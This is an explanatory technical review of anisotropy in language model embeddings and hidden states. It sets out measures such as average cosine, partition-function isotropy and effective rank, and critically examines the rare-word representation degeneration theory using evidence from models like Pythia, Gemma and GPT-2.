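# Causes of anisotropy in language model representations

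## What anisotropy is and what an explanation must account for

Anisotropy is an uneven distribution of directions among the vectors that a language model stores and computes. The model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. In most trained models, either two vectors drawn at random from unrelated words in unrelated texts tend to form a clearly acute angle, or most of the variation among the vectors lies along a few directions. Vectors with neither property are isotropic. Researchers described anisotropy in simple word vectors in 2017 and in the hidden layers of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all present language models, in 2019. They have attributed it to rare words, the optimizer, skewed word frequencies, the sharing of weights between input and output, the attention mechanism, and a few oversized coordinates.

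Anisotropy matters in practice because people routinely use the angle between two vectors to measure how alike two words or sentences are. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gave an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the vectors of one word in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other. If two random words in the same layer average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of random words, even though 0.95 looks high. This does not make anisotropy a defect in the model itself. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared 21 models from five families and found that the two families that best transferred skills from English to other languages were also the most anisotropic.

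### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It stores a vector for each token, called the input embedding. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a paper on compact token representations, examines six recent models with vocabularies of about 49,000 to 262,000 tokens and vectors of 576 to 7,168 coordinates. The input embeddings enter a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, partly by self-attention, a learned weighted average across positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A token has the same input embedding wherever it occurs, but its hidden state differs between sentences and layers. Decoders, such as the GPT models, use only the current and earlier positions at each step and learn to predict the next token. Encoders, such as BERT,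 use context on both sides and learn to fill in masked words.

At the top of the stack the model needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. It stores another vector per token for this purpose, the output embedding, and the score is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalizes a low probability for the token that actually came next. In the notation of *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), with e for an output embedding, h for the final hidden state and t for the correct token:

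score: l_i = e_i · h

softmax: p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

loss: L = −log p_t

Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, an economy known as weight tying.

Normalization steps keep the numbers in range as they pass through the layers. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor g and adds a learned vector b. RMS normalization, common in newer models, only divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and multiplies by g. The difference affects the geometry because layer normalization adds the same b to every hidden state, which can by itself move the whole cloud of hidden states away from the origin.

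A full explanation of anisotropy must cover both output embeddings and hidden states, which the literature has often conflated. The output embeddings are a fixed set of vectors, one per token in the vocabulary, that the loss acts on directly. The hidden states are produced by the whole computation, one for each position in the input text. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small decoders, of 4 to 75 million parameters, and measured both. The geometry of the output embeddings varied widely with the training settings, while that of the final hidden states varied little. Close alignment among output embeddings did not lead to close alignment among hidden states. They conclude that researchers should not analyze the two interchangeably.

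### Three measures

The commonest measure is average cosine similarity. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and the measure averages it over pairs:

average cosine = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_{i≠j} (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If the first axis points along one of the vectors, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. That coordinate is as often negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which gives the standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096, so a cosine of 0.2 for a single pair is far outside chance. The average over 10,000 independent pairs in 4,096 dimensions should be within a few ten-thousandths of zero, so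 even an average of 0.02 is a real departure, though a small one.

An average cosine near zero does not prove isotropy, because the spread of the cosines can still show that the vectors are concentrated in fewer dimensions than are available. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an example from a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The vectors that neighboring layers add at different tokens have an average cosine of −0.004, but the standard deviation of the cosines is 0.033. That is twice the chance value and about what vectors spread over some 900 dimensions would give. The paper finds that each layer's additions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions.

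Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, rewrote the average cosine in a form that a computer can evaluate quickly over hundreds of millions of sentences. With û for a vector rescaled to length 1:

average cosine = (‖Σ û_i‖² − n) / (n² − n)

For large n, this is the squared length of the average unit vector, so average cosine similarity measures only a common shift of the rescaled vectors. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether the length of the mean hidden state rises and falls with the average cosine from layer to layer, as it should if a drift away from the origin explained the anisotropy. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2 and in some speech models. But the test uses the raw length of the mean, and a layer with a long mean vector can still have a low average cosine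 if its individual vectors are longer still. The cosine should be compared with the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors, which *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports as the mean-norm ratio.

Partition-function isotropy, I(W), comes from a theory of word vectors in which a certain sum over the vocabulary should be nearly the same in every direction. For a direction c of length 1,

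Z(c) = Σ_w exp(c · w) and I(W) = min_c Z(c) / max_c Z(c)

so that a value of 1 means isotropic. There is no closed formula for the extremes, and in practice c ranges over the eigenvectors of WᵀW, a set of d perpendicular directions. For a round cloud whose mean μ lies off the origin, one of these eigenvectors points along μ, or exactly against it, and the rest lie at right angles to it. Z is then larger or smaller by a factor exp(‖μ‖) along the first than along the others, and I(W) comes to about exp(−‖μ‖). Real embeddings follow this rather well. The mean embedding of BERT-base-uncased has length 0.94, which predicts 0.39, and the measured I(W) is 0.39. For RoBERTa-large, a retrained and larger relative of BERT, a mean of length 2.53 predicts 0.08 against a measured 0.07. The 24-layer GPT-2 does not fit at all (0.13 predicted, 0.52 measured). One consequence is that I(W) depends on absolute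 length: doubling every vector would leave all the cosines alone and lower I(W). Kulkarni and colleagues describe the measure as indifferent to magnitude, which the formula does not bear out.

Effective rank asks how many directions a matrix really uses. The singular values σ_k of a matrix say how far its rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares p_k, and then

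effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

Effective rank is d when all d singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dwarfs the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value to compare models of different widths. Shifting all the vectors together barely changes effective rank. If a perfectly round cloud in 1,024 dimensions is moved off the origin until the average cosine is 0.34, only one singular value grows, and the effective rank falls from 1,024 to about 977. This may partly explain why some of the 108 models had closely aligned output embeddings despite their high effective rank.

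### Three shapes behind one number

A high average cosine is compatible with quite different clouds. The simplest is a round cloud whose center is not at the origin. Write each vector as w = μ + r, where μ is the mean and the remainders r point every which way. The dot product of two such vectors is ‖μ‖² plus three terms that contain an r, and those three average out to zero. Dividing by the lengths gives

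average cosine ≈ (‖μ‖ / typical length)²

In RoBERTa-large, the mean embedding has length 2.53, and the embeddings have an average length of 4.36. The ratio of these lengths is 0.58. Its square, 0.34, is close to the measured average cosine of 0.33 (an angle of about 71 degrees), so the mean shift accounts for nearly all of the average cosine.

The same formula shows why the length of the mean vector alone does not measure anisotropy. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, the mean input embedding of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has length 21.99, compared with 2.18 for the much smaller SmolLM2-135M and less than 0.4 for the other four models, so the paper treats GPT-OSS as the major outlier in anisotropy. Yet the average cosine for GPT-OSS is only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for SmolLM2. If the GPT-OSS vectors have roughly equal lengths, these figures imply that a typical one is about 98 long,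 so the cloud is shifted from the origin by only about a fifth of a typical vector's length.

A true narrow cone has its tip at the origin and widens in proportion to the distance from it, so short vectors lie close together and long ones spread apart. The width of a shifted round cloud does not depend on length in this way, though the two shapes hardly differ when all vectors have about the same length. Early researchers interpreted their results as cones. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues described the embeddings in 2019 as occupying a narrow cone, and that Biś and colleagues answered in 2021 that the embeddings are nearly isotropic around their own center and have merely shifted together.

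A toy example shows how an offset from the origin can look like a collapse into a cone. Points scattered at random on a sphere centered at the origin have about equal singular values. If the sphere moves away from the origin, it stays just as round, but the largest singular value grows because one direction now leads from the origin to the whole set of points. The farther the sphere moves, the wider the gap between that value and the rest. Researchers who saw one large singular value followed by a rapid drop took this pattern for a collapse into a cone, and a two-dimensional plot of uncentered embeddings along their top two singular directions does resemble one.

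The remaining shape is a cloud in which a few coordinates outweigh all the others. Suppose each vector has 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 are random numbers of size about 1 and the last is always 100. The squared length is about 11,000, of which the last coordinate contributes 10,000, so any two vectors have a cosine of about 0.91. Without that coordinate, the cosine would be about zero. This is also a shift algebraically, along a single axis, but it raises the average cosine only because the large coordinate has the same sign in every vector. If it were +100 in half the vectors and −100 in the other half, the cosines would be about 0.91 or −0.91 and would average to about zero, even though the cloud would lie very nearly on a line. Real hidden states do have outlier dimensions of this kind.

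To tell the shapes apart, it helps to subtract the mean and measure how evenly the remaining variance spreads over directions. A low average cosine after subtraction proves little, because subtracting the mean removes most of what the cosine measures, whatever the shape. Holmström and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in the middle layers of both OPT-6.7B, an English-language model from 2022, and Qwen3-8B, a multilingual one from 2025. Both models have 4,096 dimensions, but accounting for 98% of the variance takes 3,477 directions in OPT and at most two in Qwen3 (the procedure never reports fewer than two). The OPT figures fit a broad cloud far from the origin, while the Qwen3 figures fit a cloud dominated by a couple of directions, which may or may not coincide with single coordinates. There is no strong reason to expect one cause behind both, and a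 paper that reports only the cosine would not show the difference.

### The first observations

The earliest measurements concern static word vectors, which assign one vector to each word and have no layers. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several widely used sets, including word2vec and GloVe, and found that the words in each set shared a common vector between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. For word2vec, the common vector has length 0.69 and a typical word vector 2.04, which by the ratio formula gives an average cosine of roughly 0.1, mild by later standards. After the mean was subtracted, much of the remaining variance lay in about 10 of 300 dimensions, and the top two of these tracked word frequency. Removing both the mean and the top few directions raised I(W) from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe, and it improved agreement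 with human judgments of word similarity on most of the tests. These vectors came from models without self-attention, so anisotropy does not require attention, though attention may still contribute to it in transformers.

Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in hidden states by running sentences through ELMo (an older recurrent network), BERT and GPT-2, and averaging the cosine between randomly sampled words in each layer. The average was clearly positive in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds its vectors from characters without using the context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic, though BERT's next-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh took the vectors to lie in a narrow cone and suggested that anisotropy is inherent in putting words into context, or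 at least a by-product of it. The measurements are a sound historical record, but the cone was an interpretation that average cosines could not have established.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found a different profile. In decoders, including OPT, Llama 2, GPT-2 and Falcon, anisotropy was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, it stayed fairly constant across layers. This study and Ethayarajh's measured different things, so their disagreement over GPT-2's last layer is less serious than it seems. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the mean, then divided the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. A round cloud scores close to zero on this measure no matter how far it lies from the origin. The middle-layer peak therefore reflects variance concentrated in a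 single direction, which a theory of mean shift does not, as it stands, explain.

### The facts to be explained

For the stored vectors, the main fact to explain is that output embeddings are more anisotropic than input embeddings. Machina and Mercer measured both matrices in Pythia, a family of research models that do not tie their weights. The input embeddings were nearly isotropic at every size. The output embeddings were less so, with I(W) between 0.73 and 0.82 in models of 410 million parameters and more, and far lower in the two smallest. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a consistent pattern among input embeddings. Their average cosine is 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 in Qwen3-32B, which do not tie their weights, and 0.06 in Gemma 3, 0.13 in Llama 3.2 and 0.45 in SmolLM2, which do. These five models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison is not conclusive, but whatever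 shifts the embeddings seems to act where the model produces its scores. An explanation should also account for why the degree of anisotropy varies so much. Kulkarni and colleagues considerably lowered the effective rank of the output embeddings just by shrinking the batch or weakening the weight decay (the steady pull of all weights toward zero).

An explanation must account for how the anisotropy of hidden states changes from layer to layer. In all 21 decoders that Holmström and colleagues tested, the average cosine passed 0.85 at mid-depth. In four of the five model families, it rose rapidly from the input, stayed high through most of the network and fell sharply in the last two layers. The fifth family, XGLM, was more irregular, and one of its models dipped to 0.57 in mid-network. Large Pythia models also peak in the middle and drop sharply at the end, to 0.14 in the 6.9-billion-parameter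 version, whereas the two smallest do the reverse and jump at the last layer. A mechanism that makes vectors more alike with every layer does not produce a drop at the end, so something near the output must reverse the effect in most recent models but not in GPT-2 or the small Pythia models.

The level of anisotropy also depends on which hidden states one compares. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) used only the last token of each of many prompts and found averages of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia, with little change across layers. Some of the anisotropy that other studies report may therefore come from particular kinds of positions, or from comparing tokens from the same text.

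Anisotropy also changes during training. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed two decoders of about 3 billion parameters and found that the share of the top direction grew in the internal layers and then leveled off. Changes at the output are less regular. The output embeddings of the 70-million-parameter Pythia lost isotropy abruptly at the very start and regained some of it, but their isotropy declined from about a third of the way through training until almost none was left. Those of the 6.9-billion version lost isotropy gradually, and their I(W) settled near 0.77. In the 410-million version, the average cosine of the last layer fell for the first two thirds of training, so its representations became less aligned. The geometry can also change after pretraining. Holmström and colleagues found that BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, needed 20 directions for 98% of its variance at the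 layer they examined, but no more than two after instruction tuning.

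## The representation degeneration account: rare words and a uniformly negative direction

In the earliest theory of anisotropy in transformers, rare words cause the output embeddings to become anisotropic. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, argued that likelihood training pushes the embeddings of all rare words in much the same direction. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so most of the embeddings end up crowded together, a result they named representation degeneration. The argument applies only to the embeddings. It assumes that the hidden states already lie on one side of the origin, so it cannot also explain why hidden states are anisotropic. Later papers have nevertheless used the name for anisotropy in hidden states as well.

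### The original evidence

Gao and colleagues trained a standard transformer with weight tying on the WMT 2014 English-German translation data, which has 4.5 million sentence pairs and a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces. When plotted along their top two singular directions, the embeddings formed a narrow wedge on one side of the origin. Almost every pair of words had a positive cosine. A recurrent translation model gave similar results. For comparison, they plotted a set of word2vec vectors and the ten class vectors in the last layer of a small network trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits. Both sets were spread around the origin.

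The plots are weak evidence of a cone because a cloud that is merely offset from the origin looks much the same in them. The positive cosines are more reliable, since they establish a mean shift whatever the cloud's shape. The digit classifier used for comparison differs from a translation model in nearly every way. Its ten classes are roughly equal in size, so none is rare, which fits the theory, but it also has no text and no attention. Word2vec vectors do share a common component, though Mu and Viswanath had found it to be small.

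### A word that never appears

The argument starts from an extreme case. Take a word that never occurs in the training text, hold every other parameter fixed at a well-trained value, and ask where its output embedding w should go. The word is never the correct answer, so w enters the loss only through the softmax denominator. With h_i for the final hidden state at position i, M for the number of positions, and C_i for the sum of exp(score) over all the other words, the part of the loss that depends on w is

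loss(w) = (1/M) · Σ_i log(C_i + exp(w · h_i))

Each term falls as w · h_i falls, approaching log C_i without reaching it. Gao and colleagues call a vector v a uniformly negative direction if it has a negative dot product with every hidden state. If such a v exists, moving w farther along it keeps lowering every term. Their Theorem 1 states that the best w is then infinitely long, and that going to infinity along any uniformly negative direction attains the minimum. The set of these directions is convex, because if u and v both have negative dot products with h_i, so does any weighted average of them.

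By Theorem 2, a uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the hull contains the origin, some weighted average of the h_i is zero. For any direction v, the same weighted average of the numbers v · h_i is then also zero, so they cannot all be negative. If the hull does not contain the origin, let p be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. Every hidden state satisfies h_i · p ≥ ‖p‖², since otherwise a small step from p toward h_i would land closer to the origin. So −p is a uniformly negative direction, and the length of p is the margin, the distance from the origin to the hull.

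The argument so far does not imply that absent words cluster. If all the hidden states pointed exactly the same way, every vector in the opposite half of the space would be a uniformly negative direction, and two absent words could lie almost 180 degrees apart and both be optimal. Training draws them together because each gradient step moves w against a weighted average of the hidden states, and all absent words receive nearly the same update. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a classification problem that matches the absent word's almost exactly, with −h_i in the role of the training examples. They proved that plain gradient descent, from any starting point, converges to the direction with the largest margin. Here that direction is −p, so all absent words should eventually become parallel. This result is a firmer basis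 for the clustering than Theorem 1, and it requires only that a uniformly negative direction exist.

### How layer normalization supplies the direction

Gao and colleagues argued that the condition holds almost surely in any model that ends with layer normalization. Subtracting the mean makes the coordinates of the standardized vector z add up to zero, and the output is y_i = g_i z_i + b_i. Dividing by g_i and adding up the coordinates gives

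Σ_i y_i / g_i = Σ_i z_i + Σ_i b_i / g_i = Σ_i b_i / g_i

The right-hand side, s, does not depend on the input. Every final hidden state therefore lies on one fixed plane, perpendicular to the vector (1/g_1, …, 1/g_d), and if s is not zero the plane misses the origin. If s is positive, the vector with coordinates −1/g_i has the negative dot product −s with every hidden state the model can produce. If s is negative, the vector with coordinates 1/g_i has the negative dot product s with all of them. The argument fails only if s = 0, and nothing in ordinary training would make s exactly zero.

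In a three-coordinate example with g = (1, 2, 1) and b = (0.1, 0, 0.1), s = 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the uniformly negative direction is v = (−1, −0.5, −1). The input (3, 1, 2) has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.816, so it standardizes to (1.225, −1.225, 0), and the output is (1.325, −2.449, 0.1). The dot product of this output with v is −1.325 + 1.225 − 0.1 = −0.2. The input (1, 3, 2) gives the output (−1.125, 2.449, 0.1), whose dot product with v is also −0.2.

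These two outputs have a cosine of −0.995, so they point in almost exactly opposite directions, yet v is negative for both. A uniformly negative direction can therefore exist even when hidden states spread almost evenly around the origin, because the plane may pass very close to the origin. Here the distance is s divided by the length of v, 0.2/1.5 = 0.13, while the hidden states are about 2.7 long. An absent word whose embedding runs along v gets a score of −0.13 times the embedding's length. The embedding would have to be 52 long to cut the word's odds to a thousandth of what a zero vector would get.

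In realistic dimensions, the guaranteed margin is even smaller relative to the hidden states. Suppose d = 768, every g_i is 1, and the entries of b are random numbers of size about 0.1. The plane then typically passes about 0.1 from the origin, while the hidden states are about 28 long, so their angle with v differs from a right angle by only a fifth of a degree. A much better direction for the absent word is −b. If the standardized vectors are spread evenly over all directions, −b has a negative dot product with about 99.7% of the hidden states instead of all of them, but the average score per unit of length is about 28 times as negative. Gradient descent will move the word's embedding toward −b long before it finds the direction in the proof.

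It also matters little whether the direction is negative for every hidden state. Suppose hidden states have a single coordinate, equal to +1 at 99.9% of positions and −1 at the rest. Their convex hull contains the origin, so no uniformly negative direction exists and the absent word's optimal embedding is finite. That optimum is still about −3.45 (if the other words dominate the sum C_i), which lowers the word's odds roughly thirtyfold at nearly every position. The relevant quantity for a real model's embeddings is how far the average hidden state lies from the origin compared with the spread around it. Theorems 1 and 2 instead use a yes-or-no condition, whether a uniformly negative direction exists.

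### From absent words to rare ones

To extend the result to words that do occur, Gao and colleagues split the training sentences into those without a given word and those with it. In the first group the word behaves like an absent one. If the second group makes up a share ε of the sentences, the total loss is (1 − ε)f + εg, where f is the loss on the sentences without the word and g the loss on those with it. Theorem 3 assumes that f curves upward by at least α in every direction, and that g curves downward by at most β and stays between −B and B. If ε < α/(α + β), the best embedding for the total loss, x_ε, lies close to the best embedding x for f alone:

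‖x − x_ε‖² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Any two rare words are missing from nearly all sentences, so their versions of f are almost identical and their embeddings should end up near each other. In the WMT data, more than 90% of words each account for less than 0.1% of occurrences, so this argument would apply to most of the vocabulary.

The assumptions are hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. When the best embedding is infinitely long, the loss flattens toward infinity, so its curvature has no positive minimum α. Weight decay restores the curvature but also makes the optimum finite. The bound B on g is also a problem. Where the rare word is the correct answer, the loss grows without limit as the word's score falls, so g stays bounded only if the embedding does. Gao and colleagues give no values for the constants, and their bound on the distance between the two optima can easily be loose. With α =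 0.001, β = 1, B = 10 and a word found in one sentence out of 10,000, the bound allows the optima to be 2.1 apart, about half the length of a typical RoBERTa-large embedding.

If a word occurs even once, its embedding does not diverge to infinity as an absent word's does. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, notes that under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) a token's score stops drifting when its average predicted probability equals its frequency in the data. A rare word's embedding should therefore move a finite distance in the same direction as an absent word's, and a rarer word's should move farther.

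Measurements on real models support this. Large vocabularies contain some words that never occur in the training data, partly because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than the model trains on. Gao and colleagues had considered this case unrealistic. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined 24 open models and found that typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. To find such tokens, they averaged the output embeddings of a few tokens known to be unused and ranked the rest by their cosine with this average. They then prompted the model to repeat the highest-ranked tokens. OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, failed to repeat 177 tokens in the top 2% of the ranking, and only 191 when tested on all 49,575. A token's similarity to the unused tokens also tracked how often it had occurred in training, over the whole range from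 never to extremely common.

This is good evidence for the rare-word half of the theory. Absent words share a direction, and rarer words lie closer to it. The evidence does not establish how much this contributes to the average cosine across the whole vocabulary. If only the absent words were affected, far too few pairs would be involved to change that average noticeably.

### The remedy and what it tests

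To counter the crowding, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between output embeddings to the training loss, with a weight of γ = 1. By the formula in the previous section, this amounts to penalizing the squared length of the average unit vector, and therefore mean shift. The penalty spread the translation model's embeddings around the origin and evened out their singular values. On English-to-German translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for the base transformer and from 28.40 to 28.94 for a larger one. On German-to-English, it rose from 31.00 to 31.93. For a recurrent language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they reported that perplexity (lower is better) fell from 65.8 to 64.1 after fine-tuning.

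The language-modeling gain shrank when Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, ran the baseline and the regularized model in the same software environment. In the comparison that had originally shown a gain of 1.7, the baseline now reached a perplexity of 64.30 and the regularized model 64.13, a gain of 0.17. Across two data sets and two recurrent models, with and without fine-tuning, cosine regularization improved test perplexity in five of eight comparisons, by at most 0.27, made no difference in one and was slightly worse in two. Switching to a newer version of PyTorch alone improved one baseline by 1.24. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not repeat the translation experiments.

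Zhang and colleagues also proved that the penalty can fail to solve the problem it was designed for. The cosine depends only on an embedding's direction, not its length. Once an absent word's embedding points in a uniformly negative direction, lengthening it lowers the likelihood loss without changing the penalty, so any optimum among those directions still lies at infinity. They give two sufficient conditions for the optimum to lie among those directions.

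If the average direction of all the other words has a positive dot product with every hidden state, pointing the absent word's embedding exactly the opposite way minimizes both the penalty and the likelihood loss. Zhang and colleagues think this condition is likely to hold, because training pulls the embedding of each word that does occur toward the hidden states that precede it. But if most of the vocabulary has degenerated, as the theory holds, most embeddings point away from the hidden states, and the average may well do so too.

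The more general condition compares G, the sum of exp(score) over the other words, with Z, the same sum including the word in question. The optimum lies among the uniformly negative directions if

average of G/Z < exp(−4γ(N − 1)/N²)

where N is the size of the vocabulary. With γ = 1 the right-hand side is 0.9996 for 10,000 words and 0.9999 for 30,000. Zhang and colleagues inferred from these values that the inequality is very likely to hold, especially for rare words. The inference looks backward. G/Z is 1 minus the predicted probability of the word, so the condition requires an average probability above roughly 4/N, four times an even share of the vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than a quarter of the words can meet it at once, and in a well-fitted model those are the common ones. They do report that many low-frequency words met the condition in their trained models, which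 is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The simpler point about length stands regardless: a penalty on angles cannot stop an embedding from growing.

As an alternative to the cosine penalty, they penalized the squared distance between the embeddings of words that occur in similar contexts. This makes the optimum finite, since an infinitely long vector would be infinitely far from the others. It also generally lowered perplexity a little more than the cosine penalty did.

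Even a large improvement from the cosine penalty would not have confirmed the diagnosis, because the penalty reduces mean shift whatever caused it. A shared shift may also do little harm at the output. Land and Bartolo point out that adding one constant vector to every output embedding changes all the scores at a position by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A pure mean shift therefore does not limit what the output layer can express, although Gao and colleagues held that the narrow cone limits what the model can express. With weight tying, the same vectors also serve as inputs, where a shift could matter.

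### What happens when everything trains at once

The theorems hold all other parameters fixed, but in real training the hidden states move as well. An absent word with probability p and embedding w contributes p·w to the gradient with respect to the hidden state, so each step pushes the hidden state and w away from each other. A model can therefore create a uniformly negative direction by adding a constant component to its hidden states that points away from the words it never needs to predict. Land and Bartolo suggest interpreting the direction that unused tokens share as a learned constant that gives them reliably low scores.

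*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without the premise, in a simpler theoretical setting. It optimizes a classifier's last-layer features and class vectors together. When the classes have two sizes and the imbalance passes a threshold, the vectors of all the small classes collapse into a single vector. This supports the idea that rarity by itself can make output vectors coincide. A language model is far from this setting, though, since its token frequencies cover many orders of magnitude and the same context can have many correct continuations.

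Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, allows multiple continuations for each context but keeps the hidden states fixed. Under certain separability conditions, gradient descent on all the output embeddings matches the relative odds of the tokens that follow each context, while in the remaining directions the parameters grow without limit toward a maximum-margin solution. This growth does not require words that are absent from the whole corpus. It can also occur when a word never follows a particular context, which is far more common.

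### How far training gets

An optimum at infinity says little about where a finite training run stops. Soudry and colleagues derived how quickly plain gradient descent approaches it:

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of steps, ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every data set. The loss falls as 1/t, but the length grows only as log t and the error in direction shrinks as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log t. When the loss on an absent word becomes negligible, its embedding may therefore still keep much of its random starting direction. Weight decay limits the movement further, because the embedding stops growing once the decay toward zero balances the small remaining gradient.

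This slow pace is specific to plain gradient descent. Kar shows, in a model with one adjustable score per token, that the downward push on an absent token is proportional to its predicted probability, so the push weakens as that probability falls. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by a fixed amount, so the score of a token that never occurs falls by the same amount at every step, however small its probability has become. Most language models are trained with Adam, which also rescales each parameter's steps, so the optimizer may strongly affect how far absent words move.

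Machina and Mercer raised the same objection to Gao and colleagues in general terms, noting that training in batches does not necessarily find the overall optimum. The behavior of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model supports their objection, since it regained isotropy for a while before losing it again, which a steady drift toward infinity would not have allowed.

### The size of the bias in Pythia

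All the Pythia models end with layer normalization, so Gao and colleagues' condition should hold even in the large ones, whose output embeddings are nearly isotropic. To see what distinguishes the large models from the small ones, Machina and Mercer measured g and b in the final normalization, dividing each vector's length by √d to make models of different widths comparable. The isotropic Pythia models had the smallest biases of all the models compared, both in absolute terms and relative to g. The two small, anisotropic Pythia models did not have small biases by either measure.

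The same pattern appeared during training. In the 70-million-parameter model, b and g both grew longer as isotropy fell. In the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, b stayed small while g grew steadily, so the shift became less important relative to the spread. In the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the final normalization even made the hidden states less aligned than in the previous layer.

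Machina and Mercer explain the connection by splitting b into two parts. The theorem depends on the part perpendicular to the plane of hidden states, which moves the plane away from the origin. The part within the plane, which does not appear in the theorem, shifts all the hidden states sideways by the same amount. Both parts raise the average cosine, and both matter less when b is small compared with g. For a random b in a high-dimensional space, nearly all of its length lies within the plane, so the sideways shift should have a much larger effect.

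These measurements show that the condition is far from sufficient for strong anisotropy, since s is almost certainly nonzero in all of the models. They do not show that a large bias causes the output embeddings to cluster. Machina and Mercer make no causal claim, and the repulsion between hidden states and unused words could instead make the bias larger once the embeddings have clustered. A nonzero bias in layer normalization does not seem to be necessary either. Machina and Mercer mention a later LLM360 model that has untied weights and no final layer normalization but is still much less isotropic than Pythia. Zhang and colleagues had already found that hidden states in recurrent language models without layer normalization almost never have a negative dot product with one another. When they never do, the negative of any one hidden state is a uniformly negative direction.

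### What is left under RMS normalization

Most recent open models, including the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, use RMS normalization. It does not subtract the mean and usually adds no bias, so the proof from layer normalization fails at its first step. The output is y_i = g_i h_i / r, where r is the root mean square of the incoming vector h. The output's coordinates do not satisfy any fixed equation of the kind above, and the inputs h and −h produce exactly opposite outputs.

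RMS normalization does preserve whatever one-sidedness it receives. If a vector u has a negative dot product with every incoming h, the vector with coordinates u_i/g_i has a negative dot product with every outgoing y, since

Σ_i (u_i / g_i) · y_i = (u · h) / r

The same step works in reverse, so a uniformly negative direction exists after the normalization exactly when one exists before it. The explanation must therefore come from the layers below, not from chance. For randomly directed vectors, the probability that their hull misses the origin is one half when there are twice as many vectors as dimensions, and it drops to almost zero beyond that. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this drop happens after about 8,000 tokens of text.

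The direction that layer normalization supplied probably doesn't help in these models. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe mean subtraction as removing a vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). They found that when models with either kind of normalization run, their hidden states have, on average, no such component. If that also holds for the input to the final RMS normalization, the sum of y_i/g_i is either always zero or positive for some hidden states and negative for others, so it gives no uniformly negative direction.

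Unused tokens nevertheless cluster in these models. When Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by their similarity to the unused ones, 3,161 of the top 5,117 in Gemma 2B failed the repetition test, as did 800 of the top 5,117 in Gemma 7B. In Mistral 7B, ranking by output embeddings found 63 such tokens, and ranking by the length of the input embeddings found 53. Gemma's unused tokens form a cluster of their own, even though all of its embeddings are very similar. After the mean embedding was subtracted to remove the direction common to the whole vocabulary, the method still found 3,310 tokens in Gemma 2B and 802 in Gemma 7B.

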